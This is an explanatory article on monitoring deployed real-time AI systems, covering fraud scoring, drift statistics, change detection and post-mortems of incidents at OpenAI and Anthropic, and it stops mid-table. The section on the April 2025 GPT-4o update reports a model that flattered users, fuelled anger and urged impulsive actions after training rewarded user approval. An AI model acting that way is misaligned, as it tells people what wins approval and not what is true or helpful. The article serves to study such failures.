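# Monitoring AI systems that act in real time, and the limits of human review

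## What does it mean to observe an AI system that answers in real time?

A real-time AI system takes in live data and produces an output or carries out an action within milliseconds or seconds. Payment companies use such systems to score card payments for fraud, social media companies to rank posts, and carmakers to steer vehicles. Chatbots are also real-time systems, as are software agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task in several steps. All of these systems can act before a person can check the output, and a large one produces far more outputs than any staff of reviewers could read. Operators therefore rely on automatic checks for most of the monitoring and on human judgement for a small part of it.

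A system is in production when it serves real users or acts on real data. Monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a running system to judge whether it still works as intended.

### One payment, step by step

When a customer clicks "buy" on a shopping site that uses Radar, the payments company Stripe's fraud product, Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's engineering post *How we built it*, from around 2023. Radar then allows the payment, blocks it or sends it for extra security checks.

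*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in that fraction of a second as a causal chain, which the researchers used to structure seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The chain starts with raw data, such as the card number, the amount and the internet address of the buyer's computer. Software turns the raw data into features, the values that the model takes as input. One of Stripe's features is the number of cards previously associated with the buyer's internet address, so the software has to look up past records before the model can start. The model then maps the features to a score, say a 93% chance of fraud. Finally, a decision policy, such as "block everything above 90%", maps the score to an action.

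The policy deserves as much attention as the model, because a score has no effect until a rule ties it to an action. One practitioner at a bank told Leest and colleagues that the team probably had a hundred times as many rules as models.

A check or model of this kind can err in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks, and the false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Stripe puts its own false positive rate at 0.1% and the frequency of fraud at around one payment in 1,000. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block 0.1% of the remaining 999,000, or 999 honest payments. So even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be honest. Both inputs are the company's own round numbers, but the same arithmetic applies wherever harmful cases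 are rare.

### Metrics, logs and traces

Engineers can see any of this only if the software records it. OpenTelemetry is a widely used toolkit for producing such records, and its *Observability primer* describes three kinds. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of payments blocked in the last minute. A log is a timestamped message from one component, such as a note that a database lookup failed at 13:26. A trace links the records of every step in serving one request or completing one agent task. It consists of spans, each recording one operation and its timing, so the trace of our payment would have one span for the lookup, one for the model and one for the policy.

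A metric can show that the share of blocked payments has doubled since noon, while the trace of one wrongly blocked payment can show that the lookup returned nothing and the model scored an empty field.

That difference is close to the one between monitoring and observability. Monitoring usually starts from a question chosen in advance, such as whether the share of blocked payments has left its normal range. Observability is how well someone can use a system's recorded signals to work out what it did and why, including for faults nobody foresaw. OpenTelemetry's practical test is whether developers can track down a problem without first adding more recording.

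A team can have a good deal of monitoring and still fail that test. One financial technology team told Leest and colleagues that it had spent two busy weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed configuration in the intake of source data. The team stored the version of every configuration but had not connected those versions to the metrics, so the sudden shift in the metrics and the change that caused it were recorded in separate places.

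### The latency budget

Latency is the time between a request and the response. A latency budget is the most time that the whole response may take, divided among the steps. Take an illustrative payment system that must answer within 200 ms. Retrieving the customer's history takes 40 ms and running the model takes 120 ms, so the time left for checking the result is

200 − 40 − 120 = 40 ms.

An inline check must finish before the system delivers the output or runs the action, so here it has 40 ms. A fixed rule or a small classifier can run in that time, but a second model as large as the first would take too long, bringing the total to 280 ms. A check that needs only the input can run alongside the model and has 160 ms, but it cannot examine the output. If the model slows to 150 ms under load, only 10 ms remain for an inline check on the output. The designers must decide in advance whether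 a payment goes through when its check has not finished.

An asynchronous check runs after the output or action has gone through. It can take minutes, use a larger model and compare one payment with thousands of others, but it cannot stop the payment it examines. Its usefulness depends heavily on the detection delay, the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. At 1,000 payments a second, a five-minute delay means 300,000 payments pass through the faulty system before the alarm.

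The case for an inline check is therefore strongest where a single action can do serious, irreversible harm. However, an inline check cannot detect some faults, however much time it has. One is drift, a change after deployment in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, which shows only across many cases. For example, a single payment cannot show that customers in general have started to spend differently. Operators concerned about both irreversible harm and drift need inline checks as well as monitoring across many cases.

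*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, makes a related distinction between real-time monitoring and scheduled checks of accumulated data. It does not treat either as the more mature practice, because the right choice depends on how soon evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, and how many resources and how much judgement the check requires. Its use of "real-time" is broader than "inline" because it includes monitoring that doesn't block anything, such as a dashboard that refreshes every second.

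The time limit also restricts how people can oversee the system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. Nobody can read a payment record in 40 ms, so a company that wants a person to look first has to hold the payment and break its own time limit. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. That person works from dashboards and alarms, and mostly affects later payments, because the one that set off the alarm has already gone through.

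Many systems combine automatic checks with human review through escalation, in which an automatic check passes a case to a person. Stripe's *How Radar works* lists "flagged for review" as one type of payment attempt, along with successful, declined and blocked.

### Up, fast and wrong

Operators of ordinary software have long tracked whether a service is available, how quickly it responds and how often it returns an error. All three measures can look perfect while the answers are wrong. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. Suppose someone sets the payment system's blocking threshold at 9% instead of 90%. Every server still runs and every response arrives within 200 ms, but the company turns away a large share of its honest customers. A participant in the focus groups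 of Leest and colleagues described a similar case in which, after a technically valid configuration change, the system behaved normally but took the wrong action. Silent failures like these can also have many causes other than a mistyped number.

The direct way to catch errors would be to compare each output with the ground truth, meaning the actual outcome or the verified correct answer. If a payment goes through, fraud may be discovered only when the cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it, long after the system has acted. If the system blocks a payment, it may never become clear whether the payment was fraudulent, because there is no charge to dispute. This makes Stripe's figure of 0.1% hard to assess, and the company does not explain in its post how it establishes that a payment it blocked was honest.

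Leest and colleagues found the same problem in other fields. If a hospital acts early on a prediction that a patient will be readmitted, the treatment may prevent the readmission that would have confirmed the prediction. One remedy is to deliberately leave some cases alone. The financial technology team scored a portion of its traffic without acting on the scores, to see what happened to payments that the system would otherwise have stopped. This lets some fraud through. A bank and an industrial technology company told the researchers that regulation or business risk kept them from leaving cases alone in this way.

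Generated text adds a further difficulty because a question may have many acceptable answers and no stored correct one to compare with. When ground truth is late or missing, operators use a proxy signal that they can measure immediately. The distribution of the model's scores is a common proxy, and six of the seven focus groups tracked statistics of this kind. Naveed and colleagues point out that operators can detect a shift in a model's predictions without any ground truth, but that the shift alone does not show that the predictions have become worse.

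### What there is to monitor

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation. It defines "monitoring" as any measurement in that period, potentially continuous, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. This is broader than the everyday engineering sense, since a single field study of how customers react would count.

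The team used three workshops and 87 papers to derive six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the payment system.

| Category | Guiding question | Illustration for card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of fraud caught holds steady |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Scores arrive within 200 ms on every server |
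| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | A shop can see why a payment failed |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Staff notice when criminals probe the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The company keeps the records the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No group of customers loses access to online shopping |

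Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Some are also readier for use than others. Practitioners at the workshops mostly wanted better methods and better ground truth for functionality. The field still lacks agreed metrics for large-scale impacts, so monitoring them is more an aim than an existing practice.

Naveed and colleagues instead divide the subject by layer of the system. The preprocessing layer takes in data and computes features, and the inference layer turns the prepared input into the model's output. The agentic layer, found only in agent systems, covers planning, memory and tool use. The serving infrastructure beneath these layers consists of computers, networks and storage. The application and business layer is where an output has its effect, such as a blocked payment or a lost sale. The division matters because a fault in one layer often shows up in another.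 An e-commerce team in the focus groups noticed that its model was handling far less traffic than usual, and eventually found that a feature from further upstream was arriving empty.

None of the 94 sources in the review covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. But a fraud model has no agentic layer, so a source about one could cover four at most. Also, 39 of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, and a company may well run several tools side by side. The review suggests that an engineer who wants to follow a fault from bad input data, through an agent's actions, to the harm done to a customer will find no single documented approach, though it does not establish that nobody watches a whole system.

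The review also splits monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. For the payment system, an engineer first defines what counts as normal, perhaps blocking between 0.1% and 0.3% of payments in any hour. The software observes by recording each decision, and detects a problem when the share of blocked payments reaches 2%. It notifies the engineer on duty, who analyses traces to find the cause. The response might be a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version known to work.

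Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the defining and analysing. Mistakes in defining can add to the work of analysing. If an engineer sets the alarm threshold too low, whoever answers the alarms faces hours of needless investigation. The researchers also found little testing of monitors in live production.

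## How do these systems fail without raising an error?

On 12 February 2026, a routine deployment made some of the computer clusters behind ChatGPT reject requests. OpenAI (2026) reported that successful conversation requests fell by about 35% in the worst five minutes. The fault lasted 20 minutes and ended as the deployment finished. Rejected requests are easy to count, so this kind of failure shows up quickly on an ordinary dashboard.

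A silent failure produces no rejected requests to count. Five mechanisms can cause silent failures: broken or stale input data, features computed differently in training and in production, drift, feedback loops, and faults in the software and hardware that serve the model.

### Stale and mismatched inputs

The payment system described earlier uses the number of cards associated with a buyer's internet address as a feature. Suppose the hourly job that updates these counts stops running. The lookup still succeeds, but it returns the last stored value. A criminal who has since tried 50 stolen cards from one address looks like a customer with one card, and the payment goes through.

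A stale value is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks plausible. In five of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, teams tracked measures of the model's input values, such as the share missing. Only one team recorded operational measures of its stored features, such as how fresh they were.

Training-serving skew is a difference between how a feature is computed for training and how it is computed in production. If engineers build training data from complete daily records, a fraudulent payment at 9 a.m. is recorded with the whole day's count of 50 cards, even though only three had appeared by then. In production, the model would get a count of three for the same payment. Because the model learned to recognise attacks from a total that is available only after the attack is over, it does well in testing but lets through the early payments of a real attack.

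This kind of skew is present from the first day, so comparing this week's inputs with last week's won't reveal it. Engineers can find it by computing the same payment's features both ways and comparing the results.

### Drift

Drift can change either factor on the right-hand side of

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where x stands for the inputs and y for the correct answer. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) how likely each answer is for a given input.

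Suppose that 5% of payments are foreign, and that fraud accounts for 2% of foreign payments and 0.1% of domestic ones. The overall fraud rate is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%.

During the holidays the foreign share rises to 20%, which raises the overall fraud rate to about 0.5%. The mix of payments, P(x), has changed, but a model that gave the right probability of fraud for each kind of payment still does. Suppose instead that the mix stays the same, but criminals find a way to exploit domestic cards and fraud rises from 0.1% to 0.5% of domestic payments. The model then understates the risk of a domestic payment by a factor of five. A monitor that compares the mix of payments with last month's would raise an alarm during the holidays but would not detect the rise in domestic fraud.

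Broken data can also look like drift. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed processing job and an ordinary seasonal trend can both appear as a shift in the data, and that neither the source nor the size of the shift determines whether anyone needs to intervene. Statistical tests for drift are therefore not enough to make that decision.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a case of drift at the University of Michigan Hospital. The hospital used a model from the medical software company Epic Systems to alert staff to patients with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Covid-19 pandemic changed who was in the hospital, and with it the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led to spurious alerts. In April 2020, the hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to stop using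 the model. The pandemic had reached Michigan only in March, so the problem lasted weeks at most.

This drift was relatively easy to notice because it produced alerts that staff could check against the patient. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to miss patients with sepsis, staff would have had no alert to check.

### Feedback loops and the GPT-4o update

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data that later trains or evaluates it. Suppose a social media company shows two equally interesting posts, one at the top of the page and one further down. 10% of users click the top post and 5% click the lower one, only because more people see the top of the page. If the company retrains its ranking model on those clicks, the model learns to score the top post twice as high and keeps it at the top. The click data can't correct this error, because nobody has seen the posts in the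 opposite order.

User ratings can create a similar loop in a chatbot. They helped shape an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

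OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when a set of reward signals rates them highly. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal could reward agreement for its own sake. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

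Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on stored sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users who keep the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable test results and decided to release the new version.

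The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users complained widely before the rollback.

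A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured whether users approved of the answers, and the fault was that the answers were geared to winning that approval. More users would have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The useful evidence came from the testers, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. It is unclear how reliable such evidence is, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

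### Serving faults: Claude in August 2025

A model can also give worse answers when neither the model nor its users have changed. Suppose a language model gives one possible next word a probability of 0.5001 and another 0.4999. A chip that rounds to three decimal places would treat them as equal and might pick either, so the same model can write different text on different hardware.

Anthropic runs its Claude language models on three kinds of chip. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three serving faults that overlapped in August and September of that year.

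The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and inadvertently sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", so if one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too.

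On 25 August, a separate misconfiguration began to corrupt text that Claude generated on Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The corruption affected two models until 28 August and a third, Sonnet 4, until Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The token-selection fault was harder to diagnose. Claude writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then choosing among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They removed it when they rewrote the code on 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most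 likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's checks detected it. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the routing fault began.

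The evaluations showed so little partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging may also have hidden the problem. If each misrouted answer scored 10 points lower on some test, the average over all answers would fall by only 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 1.6 points when 16% were. Anthropic also acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

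The share of requests says little about how many people a fault reaches. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 independent requests would have a chance of

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 30%

of at least one going astray. Sticky routing breaks the assumption of independence, since it concentrates the errors on fewer people and makes their experience worse. This helps to explain why some users saw serious problems while others saw none. On 9 September, the status notice quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, still described the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage".

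Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they also kept engineers from examining many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Rao and colleagues list the conflict between monitoring and privacy as a barrier across the field, and participants in their workshops asked how to review system logs without invading users' privacy.

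Engineers also did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic began releasing a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished deploying it on its own platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. It rolled back the faulty token selection for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing further user reports. Engineers later replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

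### Claude Code in March and April 2026

After these incidents, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Six months later, users of Claude Code again complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

The earliest was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In internal tests, medium had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. Users' staying on medium was therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied with it.

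On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

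On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Drops of this size are easy to miss. On a test of 500 questions that a model passes 80% of the time, the standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is

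√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

A single run could easily fail to reveal a fall of three points.

Records of Claude's actions contained some evidence of the decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms she reported broadly match it. Operators could check daily how much Claude reads before each edit, as a proxy for this kind of decline.

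### Which signals would have come sooner?

Where the company gives no detection date, the delay in the table is an upper limit based on the repair date. The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, except where the company found or adopted the signal.

| Fault | Start | First signal and who noticed | Detection delay | Repair | Possible earlier signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, Michigan | Spring 2020 | Spurious alerts at the hospital | Weeks at most | Hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 | Share of alerts that staff confirm |
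| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Unease among expert testers before release, then user feedback | About 3 days | New system prompt on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | A sycophancy evaluation before release |
| Claude: routing | 5 August 2025 | User complaints | About 3 weeks | Fix on 4 September, complete by 18 September | Count of requests on the wrong type of server |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | Investigation after user complaints | Up to 8 days | Rollback on 2 September | Test for unexpected characters |
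| Claude: token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Engineers saw it in Haiku 3.5; users reported problems with Opus 3 | Up to 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Comparison with an exact calculation |
| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | User complaints | Soon after release | Old default restored on 7 April | Gradual release with ratings for each setting |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User complaints | Up to 15 days | Fix on 10 April | Cache misses in resumed sessions |
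| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | Broader evaluation by Anthropic | Up to 4 days | Instruction withdrawn on 20 April | The same evaluation before release |

Several of the earlier signals can be tracked without judging answer quality. The number of short requests reaching long-context servers should have been close to zero, and it would have risen on 5 August, when the effect on average quality was still tiny. The lost-reasoning bug also made each affected request miss the cache, which stores earlier computation for reuse. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A chart of cache misses in sessions idle for more than an hour would probably have shown a jump on the day of the release.

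Choosing such measures in advance is much harder. A large service has many combinations of model, chip and software version. If engineers watched 1,000 separate measures, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, they would face about ten false alarms a day.

The cases also give a skewed picture of who notices faults. Companies are less likely to publish a long post-mortem about a fault that their monitors caught within minutes, and faults that no one has found are missing entirely. User complaints may therefore be the first signal less often than the table suggests.

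Complaints become more useful when engineers can trace them to a part of the system. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a team's investigation of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The team found no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or its main product metrics. It planned to link each piece of user feedback to the cluster and hardware that had served the request, and to collect enough feedback to spot anomalies in a particular cluster or on particular hardware. It also planned to move all employees to the same setup as outside users, so that staff would encounter the same faults.

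## How can a monitor detect a failure before the true outcomes are known?

A monitor that relies on cardholders disputing fraudulent payments may detect a fault weeks late. Outcomes can also be hard to interpret once they arrive. In four of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, teams tracked outcomes such as the share of visitors who buy something. One e-commerce practitioner said it was hard to attribute changes in such business measures to a change in the model, because so much else changes at the same time and the effects are small.

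Before the true outcomes are known, operators monitor what they can measure within seconds: the inputs, the model's outputs, its confidence in them, and perhaps a few verified answers. A monitor that uses no verified answers can raise an alarm sooner, but it relies on assumptions about how inputs and outputs relate to errors, and those assumptions can be wrong.

### Rules for incoming data

The simplest monitors check data against fixed rules before the model uses it. A schema lists the fields that each record must contain, with the type and permitted range of each. For a payment, it might require a positive amount and a currency that the company accepts. A completeness check measures the share of records missing a given field. A freshness check measures how long ago the data was last updated. In the earlier example of the stalled hourly job, every stored card count looked plausible, but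 a rule requiring counts to be less than two hours old would have raised an alarm.

A schema check needs only one record and very little time, so it can run inline. Checks on missing values and row counts need a batch of records and usually run alongside the system.

The focus groups of Leest and colleagues gave examples such as a rule that a user's age must be between 18 and 100, and a rule that between 4% and 6% of cases must belong to the class the model predicts. Only two of the seven groups had such rules. Writing them by hand for hundreds of fields takes a lot of work, but some tools automate part of it. TensorFlow Data Validation, for example, learns a schema from existing data, computes statistics and looks for anomalies. Naveed and colleagues cite it as an example of mature support at production scale. Someone still has to review the learned schema, because the tool could flag the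 first legitimate payment in Swiss francs if the existing data contained none.

Rules catch missing or impossible values, but they miss wrong values that are plausible. Suppose a supplier starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros. A payment of €20 arrives as 2,000, which is a positive number of the right type and may well be within the permitted range. The error becomes obvious only when someone compares many payments with the previous week's.

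### Comparison with a reference window

To make that comparison automatic, engineers choose a reference window, a period in which the system worked well, and measure how far recent data differ from it. The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of the difference, especially in credit scoring. Engineers divide the values of a feature into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

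where qᵢ is the share of cases in bin i in the reference window, pᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Take three bins for the size of a payment:

| Amount | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20 | 50% | 40% | (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.022 |
| €20 to €100 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over €100 | 20% | 30% | (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 / 0.2) ≈ 0.041 |

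The PSI is about 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin's contribution is negative, and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a stable distribution and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

The PSI depends on the choice of bins and reference window. A change inside a bin contributes nothing, so if the typical payment over €100 grew from €150 to €900, the PSI in this example would stay the same. To see the effect of the reference window, suppose the share of small payments falls by one percentage point a week for ten weeks, from 50% to 40%, with all other payments in a single second bin. Comparing each week with the previous one gives a PSI of about 0.0004 every time, while comparing the tenth week with the start gives 0.04, a hundred times as much. But a fixed reference window becomes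 outdated, and a monitor that still uses last summer's data will raise an alarm at every change of season.

Short windows add noise. When nothing has changed, the PSI still averages roughly

(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

for B bins and windows of n and m cases. With ten bins and 100 payments in each window, that comes to 0.18, well above the 0.1 line. With 10,000 payments in each it is 0.0018. An engineer who shortens the window to get a faster alarm therefore has to use fewer bins or a higher threshold.

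### Shifts that do no harm

Large windows cause the opposite problem if the monitor uses a significance test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a difference as big as the one observed. Suppose the share of payments over €100 moves from 20.0% to 20.1%. For two windows of n payments each, the standard error of the difference is about

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n).

With 10,000 payments in each window, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.1 points. With 10 million payments in each window, the standard error is 0.018 points, and the same difference is 5.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10 million comparisons. A service that handles 1,000 payments a second collects 10 million in under three hours. The PSI of the 0.1-point shift is about 0.000006.

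Two very large windows of real payments almost always differ a little, and the test correctly detects this. An alarm for every statistically significant difference would therefore sound almost constantly, so it makes more sense to also require a minimum size for the shift. One way to choose that size is to run the monitor on last year's data and count the alarms each threshold would have produced in months when the system worked well.

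Even a large shift doesn't necessarily mean worse predictions. In the holiday example from the previous section, the rise in foreign payments gives a PSI of 0.23, close to the usual threshold for a large shift, although the model's probabilities were still right. The rise in domestic fraud made those probabilities wrong but gives a PSI of exactly zero.

A distance between two windows is better for finding broken data than for measuring accuracy. A PSI of 3 for a feature whose PSI has never gone above 0.05 probably means that something upstream has failed, but a PSI of 0.2 during the holidays could have many causes.

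### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model is calibrated, a monitor can estimate its accuracy without labels (verified answers for individual cases) by averaging the model's confidence scores. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose that in a normal week a model gives 99% confidence to 70% of its answers, 90% to another 20%, and 60% to the remaining 10%. Its estimated accuracy is

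0.7 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%.

The next week the cases are harder, and the shares become 50%, 20% and 30%. The estimate falls to 85.5%. Unlike a PSI, this estimate converts a shift in the inputs into an expected number of errors, which an operator can act on. If the mix had changed without making the cases harder, the estimate would have stayed near 93%.

All of this depends on calibration, which can hold on average and fail for particular groups. Take a model that gives 90% confidence to every answer. It is right 95% of the time in group A, which supplies 80% of the cases, and 70% of the time in group B, which supplies 20%. Its overall accuracy is

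0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%,

so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If group B grows to 60% of the cases, accuracy falls to 80% while average confidence stays at 90%. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking calibration separately for each group, if they know which groups matter and have enough old labels for each.

No such check helps when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Average confidence depends only on the mix of inputs and the score the model gives each one. The rise in domestic fraud changed neither, so the estimated accuracy stayed the same.

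If the inputs and outputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so does anything a monitor could calculate from them, whatever formula it uses. An alarm that doesn't use labels would be as likely to go off in the week before the new fraud as in the week after.

In practice, such a change rarely happens alone. Criminals who exploit domestic cards may also buy at unusual hours or from particular shops, which changes the mix of inputs. A label-free monitor may then raise an alarm, but it is detecting a side effect of the fraud that a careful criminal might avoid. To detect this kind of failure reliably, the operator needs at least some verified answers.

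### Adding up evidence over time

Suppose the operator has a stream of verdicts, each marking one output as right or wrong. The verdicts may come from people, an automatic classifier, or a second model acting as a judge. How soon can a monitor detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%?

The obvious method is to count errors in fixed windows, such as one second. At 1,000 verdicts a second, a monitor would see about ten errors a second before the error rate doubles and 20 after. Because the count varies by chance, the alarm threshold must be 29 errors in a second to keep false alarms to about one in a million seconds. After the doubling, only about one second in 30 reaches that threshold, so detection takes around half a minute on average.

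Judging each window separately wastes the evidence from earlier ones. A run of seconds with 19, 22, 18 and 21 errors would be strong evidence of a change, but none reaches 29. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) make the same criticism of Walter Shewhart's control charts for factories, which compare only the latest measurement with a limit and can be very slow to reveal small changes. In one of their simulated examples, the average of a noisy measurement rises by a tenth of its standard deviation. The change is invisible on a chart of the data, but a method that accumulates evidence detects it after around 500 measurements.

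In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each observation the monitor updates a running total W, which starts at zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ).

Here Zₙ is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the latest observation would be after the change, divided by how probable it would be before. For an error rate that rises from 1% to 2%,

- each error adds ln(0.02 / 0.01) ≈ 0.693,
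- each correct output adds ln(0.98 / 0.99) ≈ −0.0102.

One error therefore raises the total by as much as 68 correct outputs lower it. At an error rate of 1%, errors come about 100 outputs apart, and the total usually falls back to zero between them. At 2%, they come about 50 apart, so the total climbs. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long period with few errors doesn't delay a later alarm.

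### How long the delay lasts

The delay depends on how much evidence each observation adds after the change. The average amount is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a measure of how easily data can distinguish one probability distribution from another. (The PSI is the sum of this divergence in both directions.) *Quickest Change Point Detection with Measurements over a Lossy Link* (2025) gives the formula for observations with two possible values, where p₀ is the rate before the change and p₁ the rate after it:

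D = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)).

For p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 2%, D is about 0.0039. If the operator wants an average of at least γ observations between false alarms, a threshold of ln γ is enough. The total climbs by D per observation on average, so it reaches the threshold after about

delay ≈ ln γ / D

observations. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that rules of this simple kind are close to the best possible when false alarms must be rare. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Lorden's work, he judged each rule by its worst case. He assumed that the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable sequence of earlier data.

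Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per million seconds, or about one every 11.6 days. The table compares 1,000 automatic verdicts a second with 1,000 human labels a day.

| | Automatic verdicts | Human labels |
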